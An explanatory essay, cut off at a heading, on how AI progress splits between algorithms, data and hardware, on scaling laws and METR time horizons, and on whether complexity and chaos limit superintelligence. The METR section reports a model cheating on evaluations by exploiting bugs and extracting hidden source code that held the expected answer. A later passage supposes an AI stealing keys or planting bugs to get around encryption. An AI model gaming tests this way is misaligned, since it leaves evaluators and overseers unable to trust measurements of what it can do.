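Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same amount on a small computer as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small versions of a modern language model with individual parts replaced by older ones. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

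The exception was the transformer, the type of network introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grew with scale. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 times a year, and these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

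At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of training that a small computer could do, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over the same period. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers had to extend the trend by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the amount of computing used in 2023. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the trends by 25 per cent in either direction. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their 2024 model in which the response to scale changed over time, and these fitted the data about as well as their preferred version. Their statistical analysis therefore couldn't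 establish whether the gains depend on scale, which makes the direct experiments valuable despite their small scale.

If gains do depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same type of model with more compute each year. The model is a transformer that activates only part of its network for each word, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. They calculate that the developer's efficiency would seem to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM. It wouldn't grow at all compared with the ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with an LSTM would lead a forecaster to expect rapid software progress.

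### Dividing a joint gain

The difficulty would remain even with perfect data. Suppose that two algorithms get these scores on two machines.

| | Small machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 10 | 20 |
| New algorithm | 12 | 40 |

Moving from the old algorithm on the small machine to the new one on the large machine adds 30 points. How much of that gain comes from the new algorithm depends on which machine the owner has when adopting it. If the owner changes the algorithm first, software adds 2 points and hardware then adds 28. If the owner buys the large machine first, hardware adds 10 points and software then adds 20.

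A common solution is to average over both orders, which gives 11 points to software and 19 to hardware. Economists call the result a Shapley value. The new algorithm alone adds 2 points and the large machine alone adds 10. The remaining 18 appear only when the owner has both, so they are split equally, with 9 going to each side. These three amounts correspond to the factors Christiano wanted to separate in chess, where the 18 points would be the gain from software adapted to bigger computers.

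Averaging shares credit fairly, but it can mislead anyone planning what to do next. A developer who can't get a larger machine will gain 2 points from the new algorithm, whatever its average contribution. The average also depends on the scale. Software's share is 37 per cent when the gain is counted in points, but 32 per cent when it is counted in ratios, as in effective compute.

Both problems affect the 2024 estimates. When Ho and colleagues averaged over the different orders, compute scaling accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in predicting text, depending on which two models they compared. It accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3. Yet in the same study, they attribute only 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute to hardware.

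A new algorithm can perform worse than an older one on a less powerful computer. Chess programs that use neural networks can beat traditional ones on modern computers. But Hippke found that on 1990s hardware, the neural program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8, a traditional program, to reach the same rating. Someone who compared the two only on that hardware would have concluded that software had gotten worse.

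### Better data

Researchers usually count everything that more compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including improvements in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method of building models and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of method and text. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest drew on a much larger part of the web and was filtered by a program trained to select the most useful text.

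Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made training 1.57 times as efficient each year, or about 15 times over the whole period, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 44 times. The two gains therefore overlap a lot when measured in compute. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, but they base this on test scores, where adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 per cent of the variation.

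Their experiments were also far smaller than commercial training runs. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping the calculations stable. If so, conventional accounting credits hardware with gains that depended on software, because it records only that developers used more compute.

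With compute growing fivefold a year, the various estimates imply very different shares for hardware.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 times | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6 times | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | about 10 times | 41% |

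The last row is Ho's personal estimate, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It is higher partly because he tries to include improvements after the main phase of training, which the first three rows leave out. He adds that models became more capable during the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain this, but gains that depend on scale can't easily do so.

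Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, each roughly three or four times a year. One is based on the compute needed to train a model, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the third is based on falling prices for open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. A method that lowers the cost of running a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to train it, so the similarity of these figures is weak evidence that any of them is right.

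Better data normally counts as software, but it is harder to classify when a computer produces it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT and took only 3 per cent of the compute to train. Efficiency rose more than thirtyfold if only DistilBERT's training is counted, but training both models took 103 per cent of BERT's compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone could have trained a better model than BERT with BERT's compute.

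In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) saw signs that algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more, including new network designs at DeepSeek and Google. He also mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. But this too depended on data, because earlier training had to make models good enough to succeed sometimes.

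### Experiments and longer thinking

Running new software on an old computer shows how well it performs there, but not whether anyone could have developed it there. In the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one participant argued that most clever algorithms would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error. Stockfish's developers, for example, test changes by running thousands of fast games, according to the discussion under Hippke's second post. A 1997 home computer could have run the finished program, but would have taken far too long to do the testing.

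Go is a more extreme case. A reader of Christiano's post reported that the program KataGo, running on a single processor core and barely looking ahead, plays better than older programs could on large clusters of computers. Swapping the programs between machines would attribute this gain almost entirely to software. But KataGo's skill comes from a neural network trained on an enormous number of games against itself, which took modern hardware, so the reader gave hardware most of the credit.

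Large experiments may matter even more for language models. If some improvements work only at scale, researchers with small computers will overlook them and pursue others that turn out to be useless. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Counting a discovery as software progress therefore doesn't mean that researchers could keep making such discoveries if computing power stopped growing, and how far extra research labour could replace that growth is a separate question.

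Longer thinking at the time of use also complicates the measurement, because the standard method counts the compute used to train a model but not to answer each question. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Part of that gain comes from software, because developers had to find a way to train models to use the extra time well, and part comes from hardware, because each answer takes more computation. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort came entirely from the extra computation, since the model was the same at every setting.

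A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same amount of compute for training and the same amount for each answer. Outsiders cannot reliably do this for reasoning models, because companies publish too little about the compute they use after the main phase of training.

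## Do AI systems show diminishing returns as they are scaled up?

Between 2014 and 2023, developers increased the computing power behind language models about a millionfold. How much such an increase improves a model depends on the measure. Sceptics can point to the error in predicting text, which falls very slowly, but models have improved much faster at finishing long tasks.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

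A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form, which with slightly different letters is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C can be training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α determines how much extra compute helps. E is a floor, which researchers usually interpret as irreducible error, the part that no reasoner could remove with the information available. People can finish the same sentence in many ways, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes be surprised.

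Scaling laws are the most precisely quantified argument for diminishing returns to computing power. The best-known estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor and found an exponent of 0.050. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). The pattern held while compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million, though the researchers expected the loss to flatten out before it reached zero.

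The loss falls proportionally faster if one subtracts the floor first. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) reported in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, fell with an exponent of about 0.154 as compute grew. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

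| Increase in compute | Total loss remaining (exponent 0.05, no floor) | Reducible loss remaining (exponent 0.154) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 70% |
| 100 times | 79% | 49% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 12% |

The two columns don't really conflict. Ferbach and colleagues report that fitting Hoffmann's data without a floor also gives an exponent of about 0.05. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute the rest of the disagreement mainly to the 2020 study using small models and not counting all of their parameters. They recommend including a floor. But this only partly helps anyone hoping to refute the sceptics, because a floor makes progress towards the limit look faster by putting the limit closer.

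Nobody knows where the floor is, meaning the level below which further scaling cannot reduce the loss. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted the standard formula to their own training runs, they got a floor of about 1.05. A formula with two falling terms fitted the same runs better and put the floor at about 0.11. Under this formula the loss falls quickly at first, but the slower term has an exponent of only 0.03, so halving that term would take about ten billion times the compute. The runs are therefore compatible with either a high floor that models approach fairly quickly or a low one that they approach extremely slowly. The largest model in these runs had only 2.6 billion parameters. Ho and colleagues, using results from many developers' models, found an exponent of about 0.05 whether or not they included a floor. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns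 that choices about fitting can change the conclusions significantly.

Making the best use of more compute also requires more text. Under Hoffmann's rule, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a million times the compute calls for a thousand times as much text. Developers already train on something like ten trillion words, and a thousand times that, ten quadrillion, is probably more than people have ever published.

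### Why loss is not ability

A model can gain an important ability while its loss barely falls, because loss is an average over every word, and most words have little to do with the abilities people care about. Suppose one word in a thousand in a collection of text is the answer to a hard mathematics problem. An old model gives each right answer a probability of 1 per cent, and a new model gives it 90 per cent. The loss on those words falls by ln(90), or about 4.5. Averaged over the whole collection, it falls by only 0.0045, which is about 0.2 per cent if the old model's average loss was 2.

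Many tasks also have a threshold for success. One false step can invalidate a proof, and one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. A model that improves gradually at each part of such a task can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding with a small drop in loss. A model could also lower its loss without becoming more useful, for example by learning to spell rare surnames. A scaling law can help a developer predict a model's loss before training, but the developer needs other tests to find out what the model can do.

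### Reliability over many steps

Small improvements matter most in jobs with many steps. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, raising reliability per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raised the share of finished jobs from 37 to 90 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a job a system can manage. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. The longest job it can finish with probability s then has about

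H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps.

| Reliability per step | Longest job at 50% success | Longest job at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising an AI system's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest job the system can reliably complete ten times as long. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds less than a tenth of a point and multiplies the length by ten again.

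Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. But the best model in this experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink, though the researchers compared at most four sizes from any one model family.

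They also found that the formula's assumptions fail in practice. When they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, and larger models were just as prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Real jobs can also go better than the formula predicts, because a worker who notices a mistake can often correct it.

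In another experiment, models had to add as many numbers as they could in a single turn while being right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. By the formula, GPT-5 makes about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. On a test of single steps, they would score 99.99 and 99.95 per cent, which most readers would consider equal.

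Diminishing returns to compute are still possible under this formula. When errors are rare, the longest job a system can finish half the time (H, measured in steps) is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles H. If the error rate fell only as fast as reducible loss, doubling H would take 90 times the compute. Whether systems soon manage much longer jobs depends on how fast their errors fall on real tasks.

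### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured something close to this for software tasks. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

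In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1 of its time horizon estimates. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

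A doubling of horizons every four months is far faster than the scaling law for loss suggests. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold in four months. For horizons to double in that time under the formula above, errors per step must halve with every 2.5-fold increase in effective compute, rather than every 90-fold increase. Part of the difference probably comes from training that rewards models for completing tasks, which a law about predicting text doesn't cover, and part from models getting better at catching their own mistakes.

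METR then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. But most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its current suite. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting bugs or breaking the rules. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

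In November, METR published new results and described models' abilities in AI research as both rapidly improving and harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR to use, but its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction.

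In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam goes further and argues that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than METR's. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence that a horizon measured on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because employees may give a better model harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold down its measured success rate.

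### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more kinds of task, combining many tests into one scale by the method described earlier. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. As with Elo ratings, a steady rise in points means that the odds of success on a given test grow exponentially.

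Progress at Anthropic may have sped up further. Between August and October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

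Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also cautions that the benchmark index it relied on covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models, but there is no slowdown with or without them.

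### Longer thinking

Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers a question. OpenAI's graphs for o1, its first reasoning model, showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of thinking time. In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that a later model, o3, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in its lower-compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. That is a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in compute, though the extra compute removed about half of the remaining errors.

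Returns can be much higher when a task needs many steps in a row. In the adding experiment, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, a version that thinks first, managed over 100. Sinha and colleagues got only a marginal improvement from running a model several times and taking the most common answer. Thinking for longer is serial work, which extra copies can't replace. It can also save money overall, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

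The best scores have nevertheless tended to become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks had come from models that cost more to run, although the price of any given level of performance was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Companies face steeply diminishing returns when they pay for the best available answer. At that rate of decline, they could get the same answer two years later for a few per cent of the price.

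### Does ability grow only as the logarithm of compute?

Board games show the relation between compute and performance most clearly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards were three to nine cells wide. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until the program approached perfect play, where the gains stopped. Each extra cell of width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. With ten times the training compute, a program could play equally well while doing about one-fifteenth as much search during a game.

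The rating of Jones's programs thus grew as the logarithm of compute, so returns diminished steeply when measured in rating points. Returns increased, however, when measured in odds of winning, until the programs neared perfect play. Ten times the compute added 500 points, and by the Elo formula a 500-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 18.

Language models show a similar pattern, though people disagree about what it means. A model's success on a typical test follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. If each tenfold increase in compute moves a model about the same distance up a scale of difficulty, ability grows with the logarithm of compute, so even exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. Suppose every tenfold increase were worth 50 IQ points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, or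 a billion billion times the compute, which would put the more extreme visions of superintelligence well out of reach for the foreseeable future.

One reply is that benchmark scores flatten because of how benchmarks are designed and used. No score can exceed 100 per cent, and designers choose tasks that current models mostly fail, then lose interest in a test once models pass it. Graphs of the scores would therefore show one S-shaped curve after another however fast AI was improving. Epoch's index partly avoids this problem by linking easy tests to hard ones, but its method assumes S-shaped curves.

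This reply answers people who take a flattening benchmark as a sign that AI is near a ceiling. It is a weaker answer to the claim that each further step takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before, because the scaling laws support that claim without relying on test scores. But the logarithmic relationship doesn't measure how much practical advantage each step gives. In Hex, a lead of 500 rating points is just as decisive between two strong programs as between two weak ones, so a player with ten times the compute of its rival usually wins, even if the gain looks modest on the rating scale.

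### Falling returns and steady progress

Returns per unit of compute can fall while progress continues at the same pace, as long as compute grows exponentially. For example, if ability is the base-10 logarithm of compute and compute grows fivefold each year, ability rises by about 0.7 every year.

| Year | Growth in compute | Ability gained in the year | Ability gained per extra unit of compute |
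|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 5 to 25 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 25 to 125 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

The return on each unit (last column) falls by four fifths every year, while yearly progress (the column before it) stays constant. A sceptic who cites diminishing returns and an enthusiast who cites steady progress can therefore both be right.

The sceptic's column becomes more important once compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, the yearly gain would drop from 0.70 to 0.30. Fivefold growth can't go on for long unless computing becomes much cheaper, because a training run that cost $1 billion would be followed four years later by one costing $625 billion. Better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. If they made compute three times as effective each year while the hardware stayed the same, ability would still rise by 0.48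 a year, compared with 1.18 when both were growing.

Some sources of growth can also be used only once. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer who raises that share from 1 per cent to 50 per cent increases its reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold without buying more chips, but can then at most double it the same way. The slowdown hadn't appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress there over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

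## Do computational complexity and chaos limit what more thinking can achieve?

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a huge increase in computing power lets us solve only slightly larger cases. Naam used this to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014). His main example is modeling a molecule exactly, which requires solving the Schrödinger equation. Beyond a few electrons, the calculation is so long that nobody attempts it. The problem is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began.

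Extra computing speed helps little when each added element doubles the work. Suppose a computer can solve a case with 50 elements in a day. A computer a thousand times as fast can solve a case with about 60 in a day, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A computer a million times as fast can manage about 70. Extra speed helps much more if the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of elements.

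| Work needed for size N | Gain from 1,000 times the compute | Gain from 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |
| N² | 32 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
| N³ | 10 times the size | 100 times the size |
| 2^N | 10 more elements | 20 more elements |

Naam writes that the fastest approximate methods in chemistry need computation proportional to N², and he sees this as an obstacle too, including for an AI that designs its own successors. But with such a method, a trillion times the computing power can handle a system a million times as large. His objection is much stronger for problems in the bottom row.

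### From hard problems to weak AI

Even for those problems, a lot more has to be true before it follows that AI will be weak. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the missing steps, which in simplified form are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to the classes of problem whose difficulty explodes with size.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks unless they are small.
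3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises, but thinks that each of the first five is doubtful or false.

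Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case, and the cases people care about may be much easier. In a satisfiability problem, for example, the task is to set variables to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. Gwern cites a planning program that solved one with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions, even though the number of possible settings has about 440,000 digits. Some versions of protein folding, another of Naam's examples, are exponentially hard, but many real proteins fold in less than a second, which is too fast for them to try every possible shape. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins without simulating each atom exactly.

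People can also often accept an answer that is nearly the best. In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. Nobody knows a method that is quick for every list, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Gwern reports that programs have nevertheless solved the problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. For 1,904,711 cities around the world, researchers had by 2007 found a route at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest, which would add less than five kilometres to a 10,000-kilometre trip. They knew this without knowing the shortest route because they had proved that no route could be shorter than a certain length.

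This example also partly supports the sceptic. If existing software already finds a route that close to the best one, a superintelligence could shorten it by less than one part in 2,000. Further thinking then brings tiny returns because the problem is nearly solved, and its theoretical difficulty hardly matters.

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses chess to show how quickly possibilities multiply. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. Neither a computer nor a grandmaster could examine them all, but chess programs beat grandmasters by choosing better which sequences to examine. Heylighen explains that people and language models both cope with so many possibilities by concentrating on what is likely to be relevant. We therefore can't predict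 which of two players will win from the number of possible sequences.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the same point about hard problems in general. Their difficulty might well limit human brains as much as computers, and machines would only need better rules of thumb than people have to defeat humanity.

### Software, hardware and changing the problem

Some of Gwern's replies rely on software, such as settling for typical cases or approximate answers, or writing a program for one particular kind of data, which can be much faster than a general method. These replies are strong because they can replace exponential growth in the work with much slower growth. Gwern's other replies include running tuned programs on specialised chips and buying more machines. These may speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, but theorists usually ignore such constant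 factors because they don't change how the work grows. Tuned code is also software, while better chips and extra machines are hardware. Extra hardware helps little when a problem doubles in difficulty with each added element, because a thousandfold speed-up allows only ten more elements.

An agent can also change the problem. A self-driving car that has worse vision than a person can use laser sensors, and a warehouse owner can put codes on the floor so that robots can always determine their location. These solutions usually need some control over the physical world as well as better software.

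Complexity still limits what better software can do when a problem's typical cases are hard and an approximate answer is worthless. Good encryption is designed to have both properties. An attacker who tries every key gains nothing from a key that is almost right, and a defender can cancel a trillionfold increase in the attacker's speed by making the key 40 bits longer. Exact simulation of large molecules is another such problem, at least on ordinary computers. A quantum computer might make it practical, but that would mean building a different kind of machine rather than adding more of the same hardware.

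Even an unbreakable code may not keep a message secret. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs, stealing keys and secretly weakening software. An AI that couldn't break the code might use the same methods, and their difficulty has little to do with the mathematics of codes.

Gwern also doubts that small advantages bring only small rewards. By the Elo formula, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent of the points on average against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. This is a good argument that a small advantage can matter a lot, though not every activity is a contest with a single winner.

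### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Chaos limits prediction even when the calculation is easy. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to completely different results. Heninger (2023) gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces (5^12 is about 240 million). Measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

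The same calculation works for weather. If errors double every two days, the extra forecasting time from better measurements is

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

A tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days, a hundredfold one 13.3 and a thousandfold one 19.9. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes such returns as logarithmic. The returns diminish steeply, but this formula alone puts no ceiling on them.

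The real atmosphere may have a limit on how far ahead it can be forecast, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each improvement in precision may then add less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and the gains then kept halving, as in Walsh's example of a self-improving AI, all the improvements together would add less than ten days. The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel, quoted in Penn State's *Predictability limit*, puts the limit at around two weeks even in principle. A 2019 study he co-wrote estimated that a tenfold reduction in starting errors would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes from about ten days to about fifteen.

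Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. For 732 forecasts covering 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But they could make the adjustments only because they already knew the later weather, and they say finding such starting data in real time is an unsolved problem.

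It is also unclear whether the adjusted data were closer to the true state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim used them in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent. In a later experiment, described in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. The adjusted data may therefore have compensated for faults in the model. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to represent thunderstorms, and according to Eos' *AI meets its match*, Selz and Craig found that AI weather models fail to capture how tiny disturbances grow. A model that leaves out this growth could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

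Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and that a superintelligence might do so better. For example, a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year may still know how many rainy days to expect. Some systems are harder to predict this way, because their statistics also change unpredictably or depend on the system's starting state.

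### Facts that nobody has measured

More thinking is also of limited use when the necessary facts are missing. Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin, who writes that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but "doesn't produce new facts". Heylighen similarly argues that reasoning about societies, markets and ecosystems has diminishing returns because reliable information about them is limited. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could use them to predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has a record of everyone's feelings and circumstances.

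Suppose a drug helps 70 per cent of patients, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the rest. A doctor who predicts that it will help everyone is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a superintelligence with the same records could do no better. This error is irreducible only for someone limited to those records. If a blood test identified most of the patients who don't respond, the error might fall to 5 per cent. An able researcher is more likely to think of the right test, so ability still matters when facts are missing, but the test also takes time, equipment and volunteers.

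Known facts can also imply more than anyone has noticed. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In an everyday sense, Le Verrier had produced a new fact by reasoning, although it took a telescope to confirm it. Sosin is right that reasoning can't supply information missing from the data, but it is hard to know in advance how much is missing and how much people have overlooked.

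Heylighen concludes that no AI could gather the necessary data on its own, and that people working with AI and instruments would do it best. That conclusion depends on what the AI can use. A program confined to a text archive can't run an experiment, but one that operates a laboratory or hires people to do so can, although it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### Control in place of prediction

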